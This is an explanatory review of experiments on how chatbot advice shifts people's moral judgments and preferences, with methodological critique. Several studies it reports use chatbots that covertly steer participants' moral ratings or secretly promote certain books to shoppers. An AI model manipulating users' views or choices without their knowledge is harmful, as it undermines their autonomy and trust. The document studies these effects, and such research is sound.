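# How AI advice changes people's moral judgments and stated preferences

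## What counts as a changed judgment, and how experiments detect it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots about health, money, work and family, and some of the answers bear on what is right or what a person ought to want. Over the past few years, researchers have run experiments to test whether these conversations change people's moral judgments, meaning their verdicts that an act is right, wrong or acceptable. Other experiments test for changes in stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or favour, whether or not they act on it.

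Suppose a woman reads about a manager who promotes a relative who performs poorly at her job. On a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), she rates the promotion 8. She then discusses it for five minutes with a chatbot, which asks what pressure the manager was under and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Afterwards she rates the promotion 4 and calls it acceptable.

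*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) put 53 people in Hong Kong through roughly this procedure. Participants didn't know that the chatbot had been instructed to argue for leniency when their first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. The typical shift was much smaller than the imaginary woman's. Among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later, the average rating of acts on which the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. On average, people still thought these acts were clearly wrong, but slightly less so than before.

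### Belief, attitude, moral judgment and value

Several changes could explain a lower rating. The woman may have changed a factual belief, for instance by concluding that nobody else had applied for the job. She may have changed an attitude, which is how strongly she favors or opposes a policy, candidate or group; perhaps she now views family firms more favorably. She may have changed only her moral judgment of this one promotion. Or she may have changed a basic value, a lasting commitment such as fairness or loyalty that she bases her judgments on in many cases.

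A new belief can reverse a stated preference without changing the value behind it. For example, a mother might oppose a cycle lane outside her child's school because she thinks it will make the crossing more dangerous. A chatbot shows her accident figures from streets with similar lanes, she concludes that the crossing would become safer, and she now favours the lane. She still wants children to get to school unhurt. But if the chatbot had instead persuaded her that quicker commutes are worth a few more injuries, a survey question about the lane would have recorded the same switch.

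This is why the word "values" in the title of the Hong Kong experiment overstates what it measured, which was participants' ratings of particular acts. Someone who had come to care less about impartiality should also be more lenient about acts that weren't discussed. The eight scenarios included, for example, a judge who takes a friend's case and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. Ratings of single acts cannot show this broader change on their own. Even related judgments about the same act did not reliably change together. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved did not change significantly. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, make the general point that a conversation can shift one component of a person's response without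 shifting the others.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually detect any of these changes with a randomised experiment that asks survey questions before and after the conversation. In *Just the Facts*, for example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited American adults who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each of them to describe it. An LLM condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups. In the final sample, 336 people talked with a chatbot that argued against their theory, 364 read a single tailored message, and 203 chatted with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

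Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what happens to them in the experiment. The comparison group's answers show what people would have said anyway after a few minutes with a chatbot. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the treatment effect.

Asking people for a rating before they see the advice makes the estimate of its effect more precise, because comparing each person's two answers removes much of the variation in where people start. But the first rating may also influence the second, since people may want to stay consistent or may work out what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, however, their evidence came from just six experiments, all on convenience samples of fairly practised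 survey-takers.

A follow-up days or weeks later shows how much of the change lasts. If the groups differ by 10 points right after the conversation and by 4 points a month later, 40% of the effect has lasted. That is within the range that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports for British political opinions after a month.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, accept that this design can establish causes but think the field relies on it too much. Averages are little help in understanding how people see the chatbot. In transcripts from an earlier conspiracy experiment, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot's arguments because they thought it was naive about official sources.

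### Reading the numbers

The simplest way to measure a changed judgment is in points on a 100-point scale. In the conspiracy experiment, confidence fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points in the comparison group. The effect is the difference, 13.2 points, or 13.1 after Costello and colleagues adjust for starting beliefs.

An effect in percentage points is a difference between shares of people. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after the conversation about their theory, against 1.5% in the comparison group. The effect is 21.6 percentage points, or roughly one extra person in five who went from thinking the theory probably true to thinking it probably false. Average confidence can give a different impression. It was still 65.9 after the conversation, so the typical participant still leaned toward believing the theory.

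Cohen's d, the standardised effect, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. It lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. In a companion experiment, Costello and colleagues found a drop of 10.9 points, with a standard deviation of 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing 10.9 by the average of the two standard deviations, 20.1, gives a d of 0.54. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

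The size of d also depends on the divisor. If we divide the same 10.9 points by the earlier spread alone, d becomes 0.70. A large d can describe a modest shift when people's scores start close together. Teng and colleagues report a d of 0.83 for the immediate move towards leniency, which was half a point on a nine-point scale. It usually helps to check the raw change before interpreting d.

### What can pass for a change of mind

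People sometimes change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and it is an obvious possible explanation when a chatbot argues for leniency and participants then change their answer to a question they were asked five minutes earlier. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) gave 752 people a dilemma about a vet who infects animals in order to develop cures, and asked whether they would quit the job. One group read that the researchers expected participants to be more likely to quit, another read that they expected the opposite, and a third read nothing about their expectations. The hints did affect what participants thought the hypothesis was, since 85% of the first group thought it was that people would quit, compared with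 32% of the second. But 58% of the first group chose to quit, 53% of the second and 55% of the third, differences well within chance. After pooling this with two other experiments, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in such online studies are unlikely to exceed a d of 0.20.

Older evidence is less consistent. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports a similar average of 0.21 across 52 studies, but the predicted range runs from −0.46 to 0.89, so in some settings people act against what they think the researcher wants and in others they go along with it strongly. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence from economics in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and judge that the impact is likely to be limited and that good design can normally deal with it.

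Researchers can test whether a chatbot's apparent neutrality contributes to its influence by telling some participants its aim beforehand. When Costello and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, confidence fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. That comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it rules out a large role for apparent neutrality but not a small one. In the Hong Kong experiment, Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is weaker, because a person can like a chatbot and still notice which way it is pushing.

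Regression to the mean can shift answers without any persuasion or guessing. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, because they were extreme partly by chance. Suppose 90 people all believe that an act deserves a 6, but their answers vary with mood and attention, so on any given day a third say 4, a third say 6 and a third say 8. A researcher picks the 30 who said 8 and asks them again a week later, without having shown them any chatbot advice. About ten now say 4, ten say 6 and ten say 8, so their average has dropped from 8 to 6 even though nobody has changed their mind. The average among the 30 who first said 4 would likewise rise to 6. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this drift is easily mistaken for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

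A chatbot that argues high scorers down and low scorers up, as Teng and colleagues' did, will therefore seem to succeed in both directions even if it has no effect. The problem does not show up in their overall comparison average, because that average mixes high and low first ratings whose drifts cancel out. They did run a better check, comparing people the chatbot had pushed towards leniency with comparison ratings that had also started above 5. Right after the conversation, the persuaded ratings had fallen further than the comparison ratings, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Over the next two weeks, the high comparison ratings fell by themselves while the persuaded ones held steady. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but it also means the gap the chatbot had opened was closing, which makes their claim of a strengthening effect doubtful.

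Drop-out can mislead in a similar way. If people annoyed by a chatbot leave the study, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 Italians to a study with four weekly conversations, and the 814 who completed all four may differ from the rest. Unequal drop-out between groups is worse, because it undoes the random assignment. In the conspiracy experiment, 5.1% of those who discussed their theory left before the second rating, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. Costello and colleagues still found an effect of 12.5 points when they assumed that everyone who left had kept the same beliefs.

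People may also mean their answers and still act differently. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to spare a stranger a series of painful electric shocks. The shocks they watched on video were recordings. Another 26 people read about the same choice and said what they would do. On average, the readers said they would keep £1.53, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Some of that gap arose because the written scenario gave so little context. In a second study, hypothetical answers moved closer to real behaviour as the researchers added more. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research on sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person saves several others, and calls the evidence that people's answers predict their actual moral conduct "rather mixed".

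Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots raised the signing of real petitions by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. An experiment that measures only opinions may therefore be little help in predicting which chatbot would change what people do.

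Even a real choice can depend on when the researcher measures it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a book with a chatbot's help and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. After they learned that the chatbot had been promoting certain books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

### Preferences as a measure of success

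These changes matter when choosing an assistant's alignment target, which is whatever the system is meant to serve, such as a person's instructions, preferences or considered values. Some proposals use a preference-defined target, which counts the system as successful when it satisfies the user's preferences. This is appealing because it lets people decide what is good for them, but talking with the assistant may change the preferences by which they later judge it. Suppose the woman who objected to the promotion had asked a chatbot to help her challenge it, and ended the conversation content to let the matter drop. Would her contentment show that the assistant had served her well?

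## A single piece of advice on a moral dilemma, and whether its source matters

In the simplest experiments on moral advice, participants read a dilemma and a few sentences of advice, then say what they think is right. Many use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In the switch version, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person to save five, but most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the stranger.

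For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after its release in 2022, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording of the question. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers chose three of each and randomly assigned 1,851 US residents to read one of them alongside one of two such dilemmas. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, introduced as an AI-powered chatbot, and told others that the same answer came from a moral advisor.

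In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT had advised it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT had advised against it. When the advice was labelled as coming from a "moral advisor", the shares were 72% and 17%. Under both labels, the majority view changed with the advice. The advice also affected judgments in the switch dilemma. Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the arguments for pushing had more influence than the arguments against.

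These results come from 767 people, 41% of those who took part. After giving their judgments, participants were asked who had advised them and what the advice was, and the researchers had committed in advance to analysing only those who got both right. People who barely read the advice were unlikely to be influenced by it, so the effect on everyone who saw it was probably smaller.

### Whether people notice the influence

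Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. All of them could have been right. Suppose 44 of every 100 people would approve of pushing the stranger without advice. ChatGPT's advice in favour would raise that number to 63, and its advice against would lower it to 25. Either way, the advice would change 19 people's minds, and the other 81 could truthfully say it made no difference.

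A better test compares the judgments people said they would have made without the advice. Random assignment made the two groups alike, so these judgments should be similar if the advice had moved only the people who admitted to being influenced. But the groups still differed in the direction of the advice, in both dilemmas and under both labels. The difference shrank significantly in only one of the four comparisons, the footbridge dilemma with advice attributed to a moral advisor. Many participants had apparently come to see the advised view as the one they would have held anyway.

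Participants were somewhat more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others than that it had influenced them. Only 67% thought that other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. These answers are consistent with people overestimating how firm their own views are. But some participants may have known that the advice had swayed them and preferred not to say so, or wanted to stay consistent with the answer they had just given. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives from sincere unawareness.

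### Advice without reasons

People may have followed ChatGPT's advice because they found its arguments convincing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They reused two of the original answers with the footbridge dilemma, and for some participants they deleted everything except the recommendation. The analysis covers 1,269 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. The same study appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

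The table gives the share of people in each experiment who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Experiment | Named adviser | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Follow-up | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
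| Follow-up | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Participants were at least as likely to follow advice given without reasons as advice given with them. They did notice the reasons, since they rated ChatGPT's reasoned advice as more plausible than its unreasoned advice (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6).

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find it distressing to choose between two terrible outcomes, so they escape the dilemma by accepting whatever advice is available and justify it to themselves afterwards. They base this on ratings from people who followed the advice. Those advised by ChatGPT saw their adviser as less of a moral authority than those advised by the moral advisor did, but they found the same reasoned advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers interpret the higher plausibility ratings as people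 making up for the chatbot's lack of authority.

They reject the alternative that people followed ChatGPT's advice because they already found it plausible, arguing that random assignment should have made the groups alike. But the comparison includes only people who chose to follow the advice, so random assignment doesn't ensure that these groups are alike. People may need to find advice more plausible before they will take it from a chatbot. The experiment also didn't measure distress or relief, so the escape explanation remains a guess that fits the data.

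In the third experiment in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 people in the UK considered everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale, before and after using an LLM that the researchers called AdviceAI. Its advice on the dilemma always favoured the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it, such as other uses for the extra $100. Another group read a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the situation, and a third read absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated.

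Advice with sensible reasons was again no more persuasive than advice without reasons. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it unless something is plainly wrong. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result. Still, few people would find a decision about a laptop distressing enough to want a way out of it, so a habit of deferring to passable advice explains more of the evidence than relief from distress does.

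The sensible reasons, such as the appeal of another $100, may have been too obvious to add anything. Participants did say that the reasoned advice raised more points they hadn't considered, which counts against this explanation. However, their reports were a poor guide to what had changed their answers. They were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink when it contained good reasons, although those reasons had not moved their answers any further. All three groups were also about equally inclined to say that they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice, even though the absurd version had pushed people in the opposite direction to the other two. This supports the earlier finding that people are bad at recognising the influence of advice.

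### Advice against a judgment already made

People in the first trolley experiments read the advice before giving an answer. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, instead asked 130 people in Japan to judge both dilemmas first, on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again. In the switch dilemma, 32% moved to the other side of the scale, and in the footbridge dilemma 37% did.

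The participants were 56 students, aged 21 on average, and 74 people aged 65 or over. The older people reversed their judgments more often (39% versus 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% versus 32% in the footbridge dilemma), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Among the older people, those who reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests. Only 9 of the 74 older participants had ever used an LLM, compared with 47 of the 56 students, so unfamiliarity with the technology, and not just age, may have affected the older group's responses.

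No participant heard the counterargument from a person, so Tamura and colleagues cannot say whether the AI had any special influence. Any coherent objection might have reversed just as many judgments. They also had no group that answered twice without getting a counterargument, so they cannot tell how many of the reversals came from wavering answers or demand effects, though some probably did.

In the last of four studies in Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, 356 people made decisions about four dilemmas. They then read brief advice, attributed to either an AI or a human adviser, that supported or opposed each decision, and chose again. People were less likely to stick with their decision when the advice opposed it, and the AI and human advisers had similar effects. Opposing advice can evidently sway a moral decision whether it seems to come from an AI or a human,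 so Tamura and colleagues' results are weak evidence that AI has a special influence.

The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments, even for the same dilemma. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) gave advice to 1,814 people in Japan and compared their answers with those of 111 people who had answered an earlier survey without advice. Without advice, 50.5% approved of pulling the lever and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Advice shifted judgments about the lever but had no detectable effect on those about pushing. Across nine sacrificial dilemmas, Wolff likewise found that advice against sacrificing someone reliably shifted people's judgments, while advice in favour had little effect. Krügel and colleagues' majorities for pushing are therefore unusual.

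Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not work on judgments driven by strong negative emotions, or that Japanese participants may be particularly resistant to it. But Tamura and colleagues' participants were also Japanese, and they reversed their judgments on the footbridge dilemma at least as often as on the switch dilemma. Differences in attention may explain more of the gap between the studies' results. Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could identify the advice, and Tamura and colleagues had people read it aloud, whereas Ikeda analysed all participants. If attention does explain the gap, advice that users skim on a phone may have a smaller effect than the largest ones reported.

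Ikeda's experiment also tested a preference that people might bring to a chatbot. Participants imagined needing urgent surgery and chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man. Advice to choose him raised that share, but advice to choose the woman had little effect. Ikeda attributes this small effect to stereotypes being hard to weaken, but most people already preferred the woman, so advice also had less room to increase her share.

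### From verdicts to paid dishonesty

People don't gain or lose anything by how they judge a hypothetical trolley problem. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether advice changes what people do when they can earn money by lying. Participants rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so an average well above that across a large group is evidence of lying.

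Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, and a comparison group read nothing. Recruited writers wrote some of the texts and could earn a bonus if a reader followed their advice. GPT-J, an open-source language model that the researchers had adapted using the human texts, generated the others. The researchers kept only texts that were coherent and gave clear advice. They told some participants whether a person or an AI had written their text.

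Advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. This was true of both human and AI advice, whether or not people were told the source. The AI advice came from GPT-J, a very small model by current standards, so the result did not depend on an exceptional ability to argue.

The asymmetry may mean that participants used the advice as an excuse. Leib and colleagues cite earlier research in which people break rules for profit as long as they can justify it to themselves, and advice lets them share responsibility with someone else. A participant could report a six while still thinking that lying is wrong, in which case the advice would have changed their behaviour but not their moral judgment.

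### Whether it matters that the adviser is an AI

Leib and colleagues tested the popular policy of disclosing that advice comes from an AI. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Most of the evidence suggests that disclosure does little to protect people from being swayed, although it should if they discount moral advice from machines.

In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice on six everyday dilemmas. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy, but the model behind ChatGPT had written all of it. Answers were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and this effect did not detectably differ between the two supposed sources. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

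People who had received bad advice from an AI were still influenced by its later advice. In a second experiment, 490 people asked AdviceAI for help with problems of their choice. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless answers. One person who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share was told to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who got useless answers rated the quality of its advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 among those who got useful ones. But when it then gave sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma, it shifted both groups' judgments by about the same amount. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, general trust in AI didn't predict who changed their minds. Ikeda found no link with trust either, but that analysis relied on people's own accounts of what they would have chosen without advice,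 and Krügel and colleagues' results cast doubt on such accounts.

Wolff gave participants opposite recommendations from an AI and a person, who was shown with a photograph. Participants showed no overall preference for either adviser, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest preference in either direction. In dilemmas about sacrificing someone, participants were less likely to side with the AI when the human adviser was of their own sex or seemed similar to them.

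Some evidence suggests that an AI label slightly weakens advice. In all three comparisons in the footbridge experiments, advice had a smaller effect when attributed to ChatGPT than when attributed to the moral advisor, by 17, 14 and 5 percentage points. Krügel and colleagues describe the first pair of effects as almost the same, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the follow-up, they compared the advisors separately for advice to push and advice not to push, which makes it harder to detect a slight weakening of both. Ikeda found a clearer difference when people chose between 90,000 yen immediately and 100,000 yen a year later. Advice to take the smaller sum had an effect when attributed to an economics expert, but none when attributed to ChatGPT.

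In these experiments, the human adviser was always a stranger, and in several of them a chatbot wrote the advice attributed to the human. The results show that concealing the AI would add little to its influence, but they don't show whether people take moral advice from a chatbot as readily as from a friend, parent or priest who knows them.

The evidence for disclosing an AI's purpose is no more encouraging than the evidence for disclosing that it is an AI. When Costello and colleagues warned people that a chatbot would try to change their minds, the chatbot still had most of its effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask a chatbot for arguments on the other side, and Wolff's study offers some indirect support for this. People tended to follow two advisers who recommended the same choice, but when the advisers disagreed, neither had a systematic advantage.

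## Conversations that change which moral principles people apply

A chatbot's advice on the footbridge dilemma may change someone's judgment of that case only. If it changed the principle they apply, it would also affect their judgments of cases they hadn't discussed. Researchers have looked for such changes by having people discuss a series of moral cases with a chatbot and asking for their judgments again two weeks later.

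Much of this work contrasts two principles. A deontological, or rule-based, inclination is a tendency to reject harming someone regardless of the good it would do. A utilitarian, or outcome-based, inclination is a tendency to favour whatever produces the most benefit overall. Both terms come from philosophical theories, but psychologists use them for leanings that most people have to some degree. For example, a surgeon who would never kill one patient and use the organs to save five others has a rule-based inclination.

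### Measuring the two inclinations separately

The two principles conflict in the footbridge dilemma, so a single answer doesn't show how strongly a person holds either one. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care strongly about saving five lives, or may just be less troubled than most people by harming someone. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) separated these possibilities with process dissociation, a method from memory research. They added dilemmas in which both principles forbid the harm.

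Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, illustrate the method with a driver who cannot brake in time to avoid a mother carrying her child. In the conflict version, the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an elderly woman. Swerving would break the rule against harm but lead to the better outcome. In the agreement version, the only place to swerve is full of children, so swerving would both break the rule and lead to the worse outcome.

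The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. If they don't, they apply the rule against harm with probability D. If they apply neither principle, they accept the harm. In agreement dilemmas, either principle leads to rejection, so the probability of rejecting the harm is U + (1 − U)D. In conflict dilemmas, deciding by outcomes leads to acceptance, so the probability of rejection is (1 − U)D. Subtracting the conflict rejection rate from the agreement rejection rate gives U, and dividing the conflict rejection rate by 1 − U gives D.

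Suppose a man answers ten dilemmas of each type. The table shows his scores before he talks to a chatbot and three ways the conversation might change them.

| | Agreement dilemmas rejected | Conflict dilemmas rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| He gives outcomes more weight | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| He tolerates harm more in general | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
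| He refuses harm more when it would help | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

If the participant gives outcomes more weight, he accepts two more of the harms that would do some good and still rejects the pointless ones. If he tolerates harm more in general, he accepts more of both kinds. He rejects three conflict dilemmas in either case, so researchers who used only conflict dilemmas could not tell which change had occurred.

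Conway and Gawronski supported the distinction by changing one score at a time. Giving people a demanding mental task while they judged the dilemmas lowered only U, and encouraging empathy raised only D. But the scores aren't fully independent, because the formula for D contains U. In the table, D falls from 0.83 to 0.75 when the man gives outcomes more weight, even though his view of rules hasn't changed. Ludwig and colleagues add that D is harder to interpret than U, because D can reflect an emotional aversion to harming people as well as deliberate attention to a moral rule.

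### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot committed to one principle

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one set to reason from rules and the other from outcomes. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with it, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and judged that dilemma immediately afterwards. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

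The table gives the average inclination scores. On Lyu and colleagues' scale, zero is roughly the average across all participants and all three sessions, so a negative score doesn't mean that a person lacks the inclination.

| Inclination | Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
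| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from. Straight after the conversations, the groups differed by a d of 0.90 in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The groups had started level and people were assigned to chatbots at random, so the average differences arose from which chatbot people talked to. However, 34 of the 160 recruits missed at least one session, and drop-out could have contributed if one chatbot drove away more of the people who disagreed with it.

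The immediate differences are weak evidence that participants' inclinations changed. Participants judged each dilemma moments after discussing it, so someone who merely followed the chatbot's advice 20 times would have produced the same scores. The follow-up is more informative because participants had no adviser to defer to.

Only a little over half of the gap between the groups' rule-based scores lasted (0.52 of 0.90 points), so the decay was larger than the slight one Lyu and colleagues describe. About four-fifths of the gap in outcome-based scores lasted (0.77 of 0.94 points).

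They also conclude that the outcome-based shift was stable while the rule-based shift faded, but the study is too small to show that one lasts longer than the other. Over the two weeks, the rule-based chatbot's group lost 0.23 points of its rule-based score (p = 0.017), and the outcome-based chatbot's group lost 0.16 points of its outcome-based score (p = 0.12). Only the first loss was statistically significant, but with only about 60 people in each group, the 0.07-point difference between the losses could easily be chance.

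### Comparison with no chatbot, and effects on policy views

Everyone in that study talked to a chatbot, so it could not show what people would have answered without one. Lyu and colleagues' second study included a comparison group that judged the dilemmas alone. Among 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot raised rule-based inclination by a d of 0.77 compared with this group and lowered outcome-based inclination by 0.75. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome-based inclination by 0.67 and had no detectable effect on rule-based inclination (−0.10).

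The outcome-based chatbot therefore doesn't seem to have made people more tolerant of harm in general, since that would have lowered their rule-based scores. People who talked with it distinguished more sharply between harm that does some good and harm that doesn't. The fall in outcome-based scores among people who talked with the rule-based chatbot may partly be a product of the scoring. As the last row of the worked example shows, someone who starts refusing harm in conflict dilemmas gets a much lower U, even if only the strength of his objection to harm has changed.

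The scoring also fails for anyone who gives the outcome-based answer every time, because U is then 1 and calculating D would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded one such person from the first study and four from the second. If the outcome-based chatbot had persuaded some of them, leaving them out would make its effect look smaller than it was.

After the dilemmas, participants in the second study imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, none of which the chatbots had argued about. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they would be to vote for it. The policies, which didn't all lean one way politically, included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists.

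Lyu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much the chatbots changed support for policies by shifting people's moral inclinations. The analysis combined how far each chatbot had shifted an inclination with how strongly that inclination was associated with support for a policy. By this estimate, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which reduced their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was about half a point, for abortion rights, and most were between 0.2 and 0.45 points. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect on support for any policy through outcome-based inclination.

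They explain the contrast by arguing that people who focus on rules want to avoid taking part in a possible wrong. Voting for a new policy feels like an act, while leaving things as they are does not. People who focus on outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be, so caring more about outcomes doesn't shift all their views in the same direction.

However, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not the inclination, so the link between inclination and policy support is a correlation. A religious upbringing, for example, might lead someone both to reject harm in dilemmas and to oppose abortion. A mediated effect can also be negative even if the chatbot didn't change average support for the policy, because the conversation may have raised support in some other way. Several of the estimates, including the one for agreement with the gun ban, were barely distinguishable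 from zero. A difference in average policy support between people who talked to the rule-based chatbot and people who answered alone would be stronger evidence.

Another possible explanation is that twenty conversations about refusing to cause harm put people in a cautious mood. All 11 policies were new, so opposing them always meant keeping things as they were. If some of the proposals had been to repeal an existing law, the researchers could have tested whether participants were applying a moral rule or resisting change.

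### Did the Hong Kong effect grow?

Teng and colleagues report that their chatbot's effect on moral ratings had become stronger after two weeks. Each participant discussed four questionable acts with the persuasive chatbot. For four other acts, they rated the act, chatted with a neutral chatbot about an everyday topic, and rated the act again. The persuasive chatbot argued for stricter judgments by raising points such as irreversible harm and neglected alternatives, and for more lenient ones by raising pressures on the wrongdoer and ways of putting things right.

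The push towards strictness had the larger effect, but only 26 of the people who returned for the follow-up had rated any of these acts low enough to receive it. Their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on the nine-point scale straight after the conversation, and was 4.67 two weeks later. The push towards strictness raised punishment ratings significantly only at the follow-up, and the push towards leniency did not change them significantly at either time. With both directions combined, the persuasive chatbot affected punishment ratings more than the neutral one straight after the conversation (p = 0.026), but the difference was not significant two weeks later (p = 0.62).

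Teng and colleagues found no significant change in either direction when they directly compared ratings of immorality straight after the conversation with those at the follow-up. Their claim of growth relies on larger values of Cohen's d at the follow-up, which are probably wrong. For the push towards strictness, the abstract gives a follow-up d of 2.069 and the main text gives 2.269. More importantly, most of the printed values seem to be the standard deviation of people's changes, but d should be the average change divided by that standard deviation. For example, the average immediate rise of 1.25 points has a printed d of 1.576. Dividing 1.25 by 1.576 gives 0.79, and an effect of that size among 26 people fits the printed p-value of 0.001.

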